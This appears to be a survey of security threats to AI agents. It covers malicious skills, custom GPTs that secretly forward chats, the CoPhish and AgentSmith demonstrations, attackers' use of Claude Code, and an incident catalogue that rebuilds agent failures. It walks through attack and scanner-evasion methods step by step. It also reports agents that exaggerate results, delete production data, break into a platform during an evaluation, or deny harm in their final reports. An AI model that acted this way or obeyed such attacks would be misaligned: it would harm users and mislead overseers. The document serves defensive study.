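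AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but only 74.8% of those written purely as instructions. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction-only attacks but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills, almost a quarter. Tools borrowed from other fields did no better. DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, caught 99.7% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,979 of the harmless ones.

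ClawHub now uses several scanners. After ClawHavoc it added VirusTotal and its own automated review, ClawScan, and in June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector scanner looks for risky instructions and permissions. Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a static scanner on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of all those tested.

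These figures overstate the disagreement, because SkillSpector flags nearly half of all skills and accounts for most of the flags raised by only one scanner. SkillSpector also flagged 79% of the skills that the static scanner flagged. Its warnings have a different meaning, since they may concern a legitimate skill that needs broad access, such as one that handles health data.

Of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. None of the three scanners had flagged 50 of them, which ClawScan identified from other information, such as where the skill came from. One blocked skill openly helped agents get around websites' bot detection, so an antivirus engine had no malware to find. But ClawScan's verdict comes from a language model that sees the other scanners' results, and it may be wrong, so the comparison doesn't establish which is right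 when a scanner and ClawHub disagree.

Attackers can also exploit a scanner's limits. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One had 22 MB of filler after its malicious command, because many scanners skip very large files. Another security company had exposed this skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May, with a clean result from VirusTotal. A skill for users of the trading site TradingView passed ClawHub's checks even though it used essentially the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, with a new server and different malware.

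Running skills in a contained environment can reveal some malicious skills that static scanners miss. Zenity (2026) announced in August that its free service for doing this had found dozens of them.

### Skills that change after the check

Even a perfect scan can check only what exists when it runs. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 experiment in which researchers at Air Security published a skill that contained no malicious content, and every scanner they tried cleared it. The skill told agents to consult a documentation page that the researchers controlled. Once the skill had passed review and attracted users, the researchers put the attack on that page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The same group examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 relied on outside instructions that could change in this way.

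Real attackers delayed adding malware to their skills the following month. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that skills imitating the AI tool Paperclip gathered installations on skills.sh while they were still harmless. On 11 July the attackers added malware that stole credentials. By 2 August the skills had over 1.7 million recorded installations, although one user can account for several. The hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about the problem, according to Li and colleagues, but copies remained in other catalogues and with users who had already installed them.

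Li and colleagues propose tying the user's approval to a fingerprint of the skill's files, so that any change requires a new approval. An agent that enforced this would have asked for approval again before using an altered Paperclip skill. The check would not have been triggered in the Air Security experiment, because the skill's own files never changed.

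## People who create agents to do harm

Someone who publishes a whole agent has more control than the author of a skill, because they write the operator's instructions and choose the tools. Some creators use this control to harm the agent's users. Others run the agent themselves and use it to attack companies that never see it.

### Custom assistants that collect what users type

In November 2023, OpenAI began letting subscribers build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. The builder writes instructions, uploads reference files and turns on tools such as web browsing. The builder can also add Actions, which specify outside servers for the GPT to contact and what data to send them. According to *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024), Actions are the only way for a GPT to pass data to services outside OpenAI's systems.

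Antebi, Azulay and colleagues (2024), in *GPT in Sheep's Clothing*, built several malicious GPTs within about two months of the launch. One of them, called Psychology, offered help with personal problems:

1. The user describes their troubles and, in the published example, asks for the conversation to stay private.
2. The GPT agrees, but the builder's instructions make the model copy the message into an Action call.
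3. ChatGPT asks the user to allow the call. The user can open the request and see what it contains, though the researchers expected that few people would.
4. The builder's server stores the message, and the conversation carries on as normal.

OpenAI had promised that it would not share chats with builders. It kept that promise, but the Action sent the builder a copy anyway.

A malicious GPT can also do harm without an Action if the user trusts its advice. A GPT posing as an IT expert gave a link to a fake login page to a user who wanted to log in to Discord. A Java assistant recommended an old version of Java with a known security flaw, then added code that exploited the flaw. Another GPT wrote a working login script in Python with extra lines that would have erased the user's Windows folder.

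Antebi and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could detect these GPTs. When they gave it transcripts of the conversations, it flagged every attack except the information theft. When they gave it the GPTs' instructions, files and Actions, it identified all of the malicious GPTs. This makes sense because a stolen conversation looks like any other, while the configuration names the server and describes what to send there. The store's operator can read the configuration, but users can't. The researchers ran this check on their own malicious GPTs, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT would wrongly flag honest builders.

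### How common they were in the GPT Store

Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, examined 1,000 GPTs and found none that redirected users to malicious sites. However, they chose GPTs with a lot of usage data, so a newly published phishing GPT was unlikely to be included. To show that such redirection was possible, they built a GPT that sent users to a gambling site, and deactivated it as soon as they had taken screenshots. They also found eight GPTs that openly broke OpenAI's rules, including virtual girlfriends and gambling helpers.

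In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues covered far more of the store. They searched it for each of 10,000 common English words every two weeks between March and October 2024, and collected 755,297 GPTs. A language model checked each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions against OpenAI's rules and flagged 3,166. Two of the researchers reviewed all of these and counted a GPT as misused only if both agreed. That left 2,051, or about 0.27% of the GPTs collected.

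Most of these 2,051 GPTs were not attacks on their users. The method could find only GPTs that stated a forbidden purpose. The most popular one, with 300,000 interactions, was for getting past AI-text detectors, and people who open a GPT like that generally want what it offers.

To find builders who hid their purpose, Shen and colleagues checked the web domains that builders had linked to their profiles. They counted a domain as malicious if at least four security vendors on VirusTotal flagged it. They found 50 such domains, mostly labelled as phishing or malware sites, on 446 GPTs. One builder had made 21 GPTs that promoted an automated trading platform to people interested in cryptocurrency, AI and quantum computing. The descriptions used upward arrows to direct users to the builder's domain at the top of the page. VirusTotal rated that domain harmless, but the domain redirected visitors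 to a phishing site. Another builder's 80 GPTs, including a logo designer and a coding assistant, displayed a suspected malware site next to the builder's name. People had used those GPTs 139,435 times, but it is not known how many clicked the link.

The two studies are compatible. If 446 of 755,297 GPTs carried a malicious domain, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 1,000 would be

$$\left(1-\frac{446}{755297}\right)^{1000}\approx 55\%.$$

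A third study, *GPTs Window Shopping* (2024), reported that 89 of 439 builders' domains (20.3%) were malicious or suspicious, compared with 50 of the 26,275 domains (0.2%) in Shen and colleagues' scan. The two studies used different samples and different standards. *GPTs Window Shopping* counted a domain if any one of about 90 scanners flagged it, and with that many scanners, a single warning is often a mistake.

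None of these figures covers the Psychology attack. Shen and colleagues scanned the servers behind the Actions of 90 misused GPTs and 500 ordinary ones and found no malicious domains. But a domain scan can't show what a server does with the messages it receives, and they left that question for later work. Sending data out is also normal for a GPT with Actions. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,286 GPTs and found 44,102 separate parameters in their calls to outside services, about eight per GPT. It is therefore unknown how many GPTs secretly collected conversations.

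### From custom GPTs to reviewed plugins

OpenAI is now closing this store. By August 2026 it had stopped people with personal accounts from creating or publishing GPTs, according to a user's post on its forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, most enterprise customers can create GPTs until 26 October 2026, and the standard retirement date is 11 December. Some customers have until February 2027.

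The replacement is a directory of plugins, which can combine skills with tools from an MCP server. It grew out of ChatGPT apps. VentureBeat reported that outside developers could submit these apps from 17 December 2025, subject to review before listing. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* prohibit several things that Antebi and colleagues' GPTs did. A plugin may not collect passwords or other credentials, request the full conversation, transfer data without authorisation or hide what it does. Publishers must also verify their identity or business, whereas in 2024 a builder could share a GPT anonymously through a link.

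OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* also cover changes made after approval. OpenAI regularly fetches each server's tool descriptions and compares them with the published ones. A changed description has to pass automated checks before users get it, and the publisher can't move the plugin to another server without submitting a new plugin. This would catch many MCP server rug pulls.

OpenAI keeps a copy of a tool's description but not of its code, which runs on the publisher's server. A publisher could therefore start copying users' data without a new review, much as the publisher of postmark-mcp did with email. A plugin that offers to save journal entries also has a good reason to receive users' private thoughts, and a review of its tools can't establish who reads them afterwards. Verifying publishers' identities probably helps more here, because it gives OpenAI and the police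 someone to look for.

### CoPhish: a login button on a Microsoft page

Workplace platforms also let people build agents and share them by link. Microsoft's Copilot Studio hosts such agents on its own domain, and Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrated how an attacker can use one to steal access to a person's account:

1. The attacker builds an agent in their own Microsoft environment, for which a trial licence is enough. They also register an application that requests permission to read and send the user's mail.
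2. They set the agent's "Login" button to open the application's consent page. In the agent's sign-in routine, which its builder can edit, they add a step that sends the login token to their server. The token is a temporary credential that carries whatever permissions the user grants.
3. They turn on the agent's demo website and send the target a link to it. The address begins with copilotstudio.microsoft.com.
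4. The target clicks "Login", accepts the permissions and copies a numeric code into the chat. The code looks odd, but it is a standard part of signing in to these agents.
5. The agent receives the token and forwards it to the attacker. The target can go on chatting and gets no sign that anything has happened.

Checking the address, the usual advice against phishing, doesn't help here because the address really is Microsoft's. A company can't easily block the domain either, because its own staff may use agents there. The theft doesn't appear in the target's web traffic, because Microsoft's servers send the token to the attacker.

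Who is at risk depends on what permissions people can grant. When Datadog published its demonstration in October 2025, Microsoft's default policy let ordinary users give an application access to their mail, chats and calendars, but not their files. They could do this only for applications registered inside their own organisation, so the attacker needed an account there first. An outsider could instead target an application administrator, who can approve any permission for any application. Microsoft announced a stricter default for late October that would let ordinary users grant access only to their OneNote notebooks. The new default did not change what administrators can approve.

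SC Media called CoPhish a campaign, but Datadog described a test on its own accounts and reported no victims.

Datadog recommends watching for new consents to applications, new agents and changes to an agent's sign-in routine. If the attacker built the agent elsewhere, only the consent will appear in the target organisation's logs. Logs for agents inside the organisation have also been incomplete. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) reports that from at least late August to late September 2025, Microsoft did not log when someone shared or published an agent, or changed its login or conversation logging settings. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed the login requirement, turned off conversation logging, published the agent and then questioned it anonymously about the company's data, without leaving a record of the changes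 or the conversation.

Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October. In later tests, changes to login and logging settings again appeared only some of the time. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it could not reproduce the problem.

### AgentSmith: a shared agent with its author's proxy

LangSmith is a service for building and monitoring language model applications. Its Prompt Hub is a public library where people share prompts, many of which work as complete agents. A shared agent includes settings as well as text, and the settings can include a proxy, a server that passes requests on to the model.

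The security company Noma found that an attacker could publish a useful-looking agent preset to use the attacker's own proxy. A user who ran it would get normal answers, but everything would pass through the attacker's server. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* lists uploaded files, voice input and the user's OpenAI API key among the data the attacker could collect. With the key, an attacker could keep using the victim's account. The proxy could also change the answers by impersonating the model (Alger, 2025, *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses*). The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10.

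This attack steals data through a network setting that came with the agent, while the model works normally. It needs no prompt injection or malicious instructions, so a reviewer who read only the agent's prompt would find nothing wrong. Sharing agents by link or library helps the attacker because one click copies the settings along with the part the user wanted.

LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, deployed a fix in November 2024, eight days after learning of the flaw. According to BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data*, users now see a warning when they copy an agent with a custom proxy, and a banner on the agent's page. LangChain said, correctly, that the flaw affected only people who "actively chose to interact with malicious public prompts", but before the fix those people had no warning that a prompt was malicious.

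A similar problem turned up in May 2026 in the software that lets developers' programs fetch public prompts from the library automatically. CraftedSignal (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-45134, that made the software apply the settings in a stranger's prompt much as it would those in a prompt from the developer's own organisation. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026) lists interception of model traffic through an attacker's server among the likely results. Developers would not see a warning on the library's web page when their programs fetch a prompt this way, because the programs never display the page. The OSV advisory adds that prompts from inside the organisation can be dangerous too, because anyone with a leaked LangSmith key may be able to replace them.

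### Agents aimed at other organisations

In the other kind of case, the creator is the agent's only user and the victims are outsiders. The best-known examples come from two reports Anthropic published in 2025 about people using Claude Code for attacks.

Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report describes one criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions. The criminal demanded ransoms, some above $500,000, by threatening to publish the data rather than by encrypting it. Claude Code scanned for vulnerable systems, collected credentials and helped break into networks. It also chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal gave it standing instructions and a cover story about authorised security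 testing in a CLAUDE.md file, the same kind of file that malicious skills can alter. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity and shared technical details of the attack with the authorities.

The second report, from November 2025, describes espionage by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. It connected Claude Code to ordinary penetration testing tools through MCP servers and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless out of context. Its operators told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences.

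Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. This figure is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to attacking it, or to decide which data to take. Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check what it told them.

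The cover story worked until mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The report contains no server addresses or file fingerprints that other companies could use to look for the group, so outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's account.

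Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 describes MCP servers and a custom framework around Claude Code. It doesn't mention agent skills, though people sometimes cite the campaign as an attack that used them. Anthropic launched skills in October 2025, a month after it detected the campaign.

In both cases the attackers used Anthropic's service, so the company could compare requests from many sessions and close the accounts. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers, only the targets can notice the attack.

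### What a platform can see of a creator

A store or model provider knows things about a creator that no user of the agent can see, and some of them are available before anyone has run it. (The signals in a running session are a separate matter.) These are the main ones:

| Signal | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New account | ClawHub let week-old GitHub accounts publish before the ClawHavoc campaign | Every honest creator starts with a new account |
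| Bulk publishing | One builder made 97 GPTs in four hours | A company may publish an assistant for each product |
| Copied text | 85 malicious skills shared 26 identical lines | Many creators start from a template |
| Undeclared destination | The proxy in AgentSmith, or the extra step in CoPhish's sign-in routine | Companies use proxies and monitoring services |
| Request for credentials | The fake Discord login page | Some agents have to log in to a service |

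How well a signal works depends on which creators the platform wants to find. One builder published 97 GPTs on 11 January 2024, the day after the GPT Store opened, all for evading AI-text detectors. But 1,509 of the 1,634 builders of openly misused GPTs had made only one, so a rule against bulk publishing would have missed at least 74% of the openly misused GPTs. The rule would have worked much better against the 50 builders with malicious domains, since half of them made 421 of the group's 446 GPTs and the rest made one each.

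Comparing new submissions with removed ones takes little effort and would have caught some returning builders. Shen and colleagues found five who rebuilt a GPT after OpenAI had taken it down. OpenAI removed one builder's "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" around the end of July 2024, and the builder published "Vortex GPT" from the same account on 3 August. When the researchers sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs, it removed 1,316 within two weeks, though many had been in the store for months by then.

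A linked social account is weak evidence that a builder is honest. Builders of misused GPTs were slightly more likely than others to link a LinkedIn, GitHub or X account to their profile, perhaps to look credible or attract followers. Payment details are harder to fake than a profile, but Antebi and colleagues assumed that a serious attacker would use false ones.

Undeclared destinations are probably the most useful signal in the table, because the platform can compare them with the agent's stated purpose. A therapy assistant has little reason to send every message to an unknown server, however old the account is. But the platform has to check where the data finally goes. Three of the builders in Shen and colleagues' study linked to a domain that scanners rated harmless but that redirected visitors to a malicious one, so checking only the declared address would have cleared all three.

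### Telling attackers from security testers

Legitimate security testers also produce most of these signals. Penetration testers scan networks, write exploits and collect passwords with the owner's permission. "Pentester" and "cybersecurity" were among the most typical words in the 148 GPTs that Shen and colleagues classed as malware-related, and security testing programs also looked suspicious in Liu and colleagues' study of skills. A provider that banned everyone who looked like an attacker would take useful tools away from the people who find and fix weaknesses.

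The attackers know this, which is why both of the groups that Anthropic caught claimed to be testers. A model with access only to the conversation can't check such a claim, but the provider can ask who the customer is and whether the owner of the target system has agreed to the test. The provider can also review the account's activity over weeks. A tester normally has a client and an agreed list of systems. Writing ransom notes, or targeting about thirty unrelated companies and government agencies without being able to show a contract with any of them, would be unusual for a tester.

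Verifying testers works less well for independent researchers, who often look for flaws without a contract and may not want to identify themselves. It also fails if an attacker takes over a verified tester's account. In those cases, a provider could restrict the most dangerous requests while it investigates, which would delay honest researchers without closing their accounts.

The objection is weaker for agents published for strangers to use, because a tester can show that a GPT leaks conversations by using a private copy and their own messages, without the public trying it. OpenAI flagged and removed some of Antebi and colleagues' GPTs during development, but the researchers got around many of the defences and finished the study.

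## What the incident record shows

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers. To study the harm agents cause outside demonstrations, Wang and colleagues' ROGUE-AI project collected 253 reported agent incidents made public between January 2025 and October 2026. The team rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline to test whether the reported cause produces the harm.

### Demonstrated attacks and real harm

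Language models did most of the searching and sorting. One agent compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem, and corrected 76 of the 253, usually changing a number, date or model name. Two reports contradicted their sources. One said an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found that human error was the cause. Removing these two and another seven that remained unconfirmed left 244 reports.

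Wang and colleagues kept an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and they could recreate the incident without training a model. This left 199 incidents. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where an agent did what its malicious owner wanted. The catalogue therefore includes malicious skills and tool servers, but not attacks like those criminals and spies carried out with Claude Code.

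The 199 incidents include attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products and harm "in the wild", meaning real harm outside any test or demonstration:

| Kind of evidence | Incidents | No attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' attacks on shipped products | 89 | 1 | 76 |
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 62 | 2 |
| Vendors' evaluations and threat reports | 38 | 27 | 4 |
| All | 199 | 90 | 82 |

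Prompt injection is the most common cause in the catalogue, at 41% of cases, but nearly all of those cases are demonstrations. It caused only two incidents in the wild, and attackers used other methods in another eight.

Data loss was the most common harm in the wild, with 32 incidents. In 23 of the 72 incidents, the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database, folder or amount of money. In another 21, it took a serious step that would normally have needed a person's approval. Malicious or altered components, such as skills and MCP servers, caused 21 of the 199 incidents overall.

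The catalogue contains 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker rose much less, from 50 to 59. Wider use of agents or more press interest could explain the first increase. The count of incidents with an attacker mostly reflects how many demonstrations researchers publish, so it is a poor measure of how active real attackers are.

An incident can look like an attack to its victim even when no outsider directed the agents, as happened at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the platform and reached internal datasets and credentials. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a board that nobody had assigned to them, and 700 of them joined the attack.

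Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step of this incident with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed for their task. When the configuration file listed an unassigned message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there. When the file listed a read-only copy of the board instead, no agent posted.

### How far to trust the labels

Models also labelled each incident's cause and whether it had an attacker. Two models from different vendors did this for every incident, and a third settled disagreements. One of the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with both labels in all of them.

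As a further test, a model relabelled the 72 incidents in the wild without seeing the existing labels. It agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of them, or 92%. But when most incidents have no attacker, two labellers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

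The result was 0.68, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The labels are fairly reliable but not exact. Even if all six disagreements were attacks that the original labels missed, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have had no attacker.

The selection of incidents is a bigger source of uncertainty. The catalogue contains only incidents that someone made public, and it counts one deleted inbox the same as a campaign with thousands of victims. Another catalogue, the Agent Incident Registry, lists 92 safety failures without an adversary among 487 records, a much smaller share than the 90 of 199 in ROGUE-AI. The two use different categories, so the shares aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows how much the mix of incidents can depend on the collectors' rules.

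### Rebuilding an incident with and without its cause

A news report usually blames something for an incident, but it can't establish that the harm would have stopped without it. Wang and colleagues therefore built two copies of each scenario, one with the blamed hazard and a matched control without it. For a hazard $H$, a harm $h$ and a model $M$, they estimated

$$\tau_M=\Pr[h\mid \mathrm{do}(H)]-\Pr[h\mid \mathrm{do}(\neg H)].$$

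Here "do" means the experimenter sets the condition. The two copies should differ only in the hazard, so if harm is more common in the copy that has it, the report's explanation is probably right for that model.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, the cause was a setup in which development work and the live site shared a database. In a reconstruction of the incident, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search. If the agent runs the project's tests to check its fix, the tests wipe 1,206 live records. The control uses the same tests with a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

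The control for a prompt injection replaced the attacker's text with neutral text of the same length. After each session, a program checked account balances, files and sent mail for evidence of harm, without relying on what the agent said it had done.

There were 108 of these replications, because some incidents had more than one. Five models ran each condition three times. The table gives the share of sessions with the hazard that ended in harm:

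| Cause | Replications | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction (prompt injection) | 43 | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Untrusted component | 13 | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 43% | 44% | 32% | 43% |
| All without an attacker | 48 | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |
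| All replications | 108 | 19% | 33% | 31% | 18% | 25% |

In the controls, the overall harm rate was at most 1% for every model, so the reported hazards explain nearly all of the harm in these tests. The rates in the replications don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because every replication exposes the agent to a known hazard.

All five models caused more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, although for DeepSeek the difference was only one percentage point. When malicious components are also counted, three of the five caused more harm with an attacker than without one, though not all by a clear margin.

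The twelve replications of published injection exploits on real products, including EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. Some attacks failed by accident, as in ClawsBench, because the model never received the planted text. The text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with suitable logs. Some replications also lacked a detail of the original product, such as an interface that loads images automatically.

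Wang and colleagues restored such details and reran eight of the exploits. The older GPT-4.1-mini reproduced five, while the five main models each reproduced between none and four. EchoLeak still failed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 identified EchoLeak's instructions as an attack. Newer models seem better at resisting known exploits, but this is weak evidence of how well they would resist an attacker who writes new ones.

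Malicious components succeeded much more often than injected instructions because the agent had been asked to use them. In 30 repeated sessions, GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer 28 times. It also sent mail every time through a server that secretly added a recipient, much as postmark-mcp did. The email result reflects the server more than the model, since any email the agent sends counts as harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with injected instructions but caused harm in 62% of sessions with malicious components. A company that chose a model for its resistance to injection would still need to check what its users install.

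The researchers eventually reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 replications by also using older models, giving agents more time and restoring missing details. Most of the remaining failures came from reports that left out what had happened before the harmful step. A failed replication therefore doesn't prove that a report was wrong.

The five main models are also no longer the newest. On 63 of the replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15–35% for the five main models. The comparison covers only part of the original test because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in another 30 replications.

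### Which defences worked

About half of the replications had a version with one or more defences taken from the original report or the vendor's fix. For some of these, the researchers also wrote an adaptive version, which tried to cause the same harm in a form the defence might miss. Adding up the sessions for all five models gives:

| Defence | Harm with the defence | Harm in the adaptive version |
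|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on outside text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as approved lists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Only 25 of the 62 defended replications had an adaptive version, so the two columns cover different sets of incidents. Still, the results for tool checks are a reason to avoid rules that look for only one form of an action. One check searched outgoing messages for account balances but not their attachments, and the adaptive version asked for the balances as a spreadsheet file.

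A well-chosen check can stop an attack that the model cannot detect. When a tool's description changed after the user had approved it, harm followed in 15 of the 16 sessions where the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of the 16 where the program compared a fingerprint of the description at every call.

Confirmation probably looks better here than it would in practice, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task required and never got tired or careless. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that real users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. GPT-5.6-luna also finished a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any defence (94 of 234, or 40%). The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation, although the tasks run with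 confirmation differed from those run without a defence.

Data tracking has the most convincing result in the table, since it held up fairly well in the adaptive versions and let GPT-5.6-luna finish 18 of 27 tasks. The strictest version of CaMeL reduced task completion much more in the test by Choi and colleagues, but the tasks and tracking methods differed.

A filter for injected instructions can't prevent harm that occurs without them. For such cases, Wang and colleagues tried adding a warning about the hazard after each tool result. In the Replit example, the warning was that the tests drop the production database. They used the replications in which each model had most often caused harm, so the rates of harm before the warning was added were 85–98%. The warning cut the rate to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. A neutral note of the same length left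 it at 83–98%, and repeating the user's rule left it at 67–80%. However, someone has to know about the hazard before they can write the warning.

### What people plant on web pages

Incident reports start with harm that somebody noticed, but researchers can also search for injected instructions directly, whether or not an agent ever followed them. Khodayari and colleagues checked 1.2 billion web addresses and found 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Their often-quoted total of 15,387 also includes instructions from targeted searches of two other databases, so dividing it by 1.2 billion would slightly overstate how common injected instructions are.

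Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions are meant to obtain data, nine of them the agent's system prompt and four other secrets. Disrupting the agent is the aim of 8,894, mostly by making it produce useless output such as random numbers. About 4,100 are meant to stop AI systems from reusing the page's content, and about 3,100 are meant to expose visitors that are bots. (An instruction can have more than one purpose.) Destructive commands, such as one to delete a database, appear in 157.

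The researchers asked 13 models to summarise the page, testing 100 different injected instructions in four page formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. Small models followed the instruction in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6% of runs across all formats (5 of 800). In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

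These tests don't measure how often a web agent would leak data. The models had no tools to misuse, and the instructions were mostly crude and not written for a particular agent. The search looked for known English phrases on public pages, so it would miss a reworded attack or a page that shows the instruction only to AI visitors. It also couldn't cover private mailboxes, where a thief would have more to gain.

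Google ran a similar search in monthly snapshots of the web and reported in April 2026 that malicious cases had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be tens of cases or thousands. Most of what it found was pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep agents away. The few attempts at data theft were simple, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the web as gradually filling with traps for agents, which sounds more dramatic than Google's own account.

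Some attackers do plant instructions to make money. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) describes one instruction for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to buy running shoes and a third to make a donation. A page selling "military glasses" contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve its advertisement. The two Zscaler campaigns mentioned earlier probably took more effort, because the attackers also had to get their sites into search results.

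Unit 42, which sells protection against web pages containing prompt injections, says that attackers are actively using them as a weapon. Its evidence shows attempts, but it knew of no confirmed success against an advertising checker, and its payment examples describe the instructions on the pages without identifying anyone who lost money. It classified 14.2% of the attacks in its data as attempts to destroy data, but didn't publish the underlying count. Google thought that most of the destructive instructions it found were experiments or pranks.

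### Are attacks rare, or do they go unnoticed?

A member of Anthropic's detection and response team gave a similar ranking to ROGUE-AI's at the BSidesSF security conference in March 2026, saying that the most common failure was an agent with good intentions and too little context, rather like a careless employee. This is one team's experience, but the team deals with real agents and can see records that outsiders can't.

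The same selection problem may affect both sources, because people can rank only the failures they notice. Let $N_i$ be the true number of harmful injections and $N_e$ the true number of incidents without an attacker. Let $r_i$ and $r_e$ be the chances that an incident of each kind becomes public. ROGUE-AI's counts then suggest

$$\frac{N_i}{N_e}=\frac{2}{62}\cdot\frac{r_e}{r_i}.$$

If incidents with and without an attacker were equally common, those without one would have to be 31 times as likely to become public. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, chance alone could put the factor as low as about 9 or as high as 250.

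Data theft may be reported much less often than data loss. The owner of a deleted database soon finds out, but a victim can easily miss a theft because the copied files are still in place. Disclosure of data was the most common result of the injections that researchers demonstrated, occurring in 44 of 76. Of the 72 known incidents in the wild, only 10 involved disclosure, while 32 involved data loss.

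Records may not help much in detecting data theft. Anthropic says that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. A saved trace would also contain the poisoned result, but someone would have to read the trace to find it.

In one attack that outside researchers reported to Anthropic, a malicious file made Anthropic's Cowork agent upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The security proxy let the upload through because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. The request looked like any other customer's to Anthropic's servers.

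Anthropic also tested what would happen if an attacker tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a normal work request, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A catalogue of injections might miss a real attack of this kind, since the logs would show an employee asking for the work.

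Agents' own accounts of what they did are also unreliable. In ROGUE-AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. An attacker can make this worse by telling the agent to hide what it did. Participants in Gray Swan's competition did this successfully thousands of times.

There is also good evidence that successful attacks are uncommon. Data theft can go unnoticed, but victims would notice a missing $5,000 or an empty database. People have planted instructions on the web meant to cause both. If these often worked, the victims would probably complain as loudly as people whose agents made mistakes, and ROGUE-AI's searches found many complaints of that kind. Google found little use of published theft techniques, which also suggests that few attackers had adopted them by early 2026, at least on public websites.

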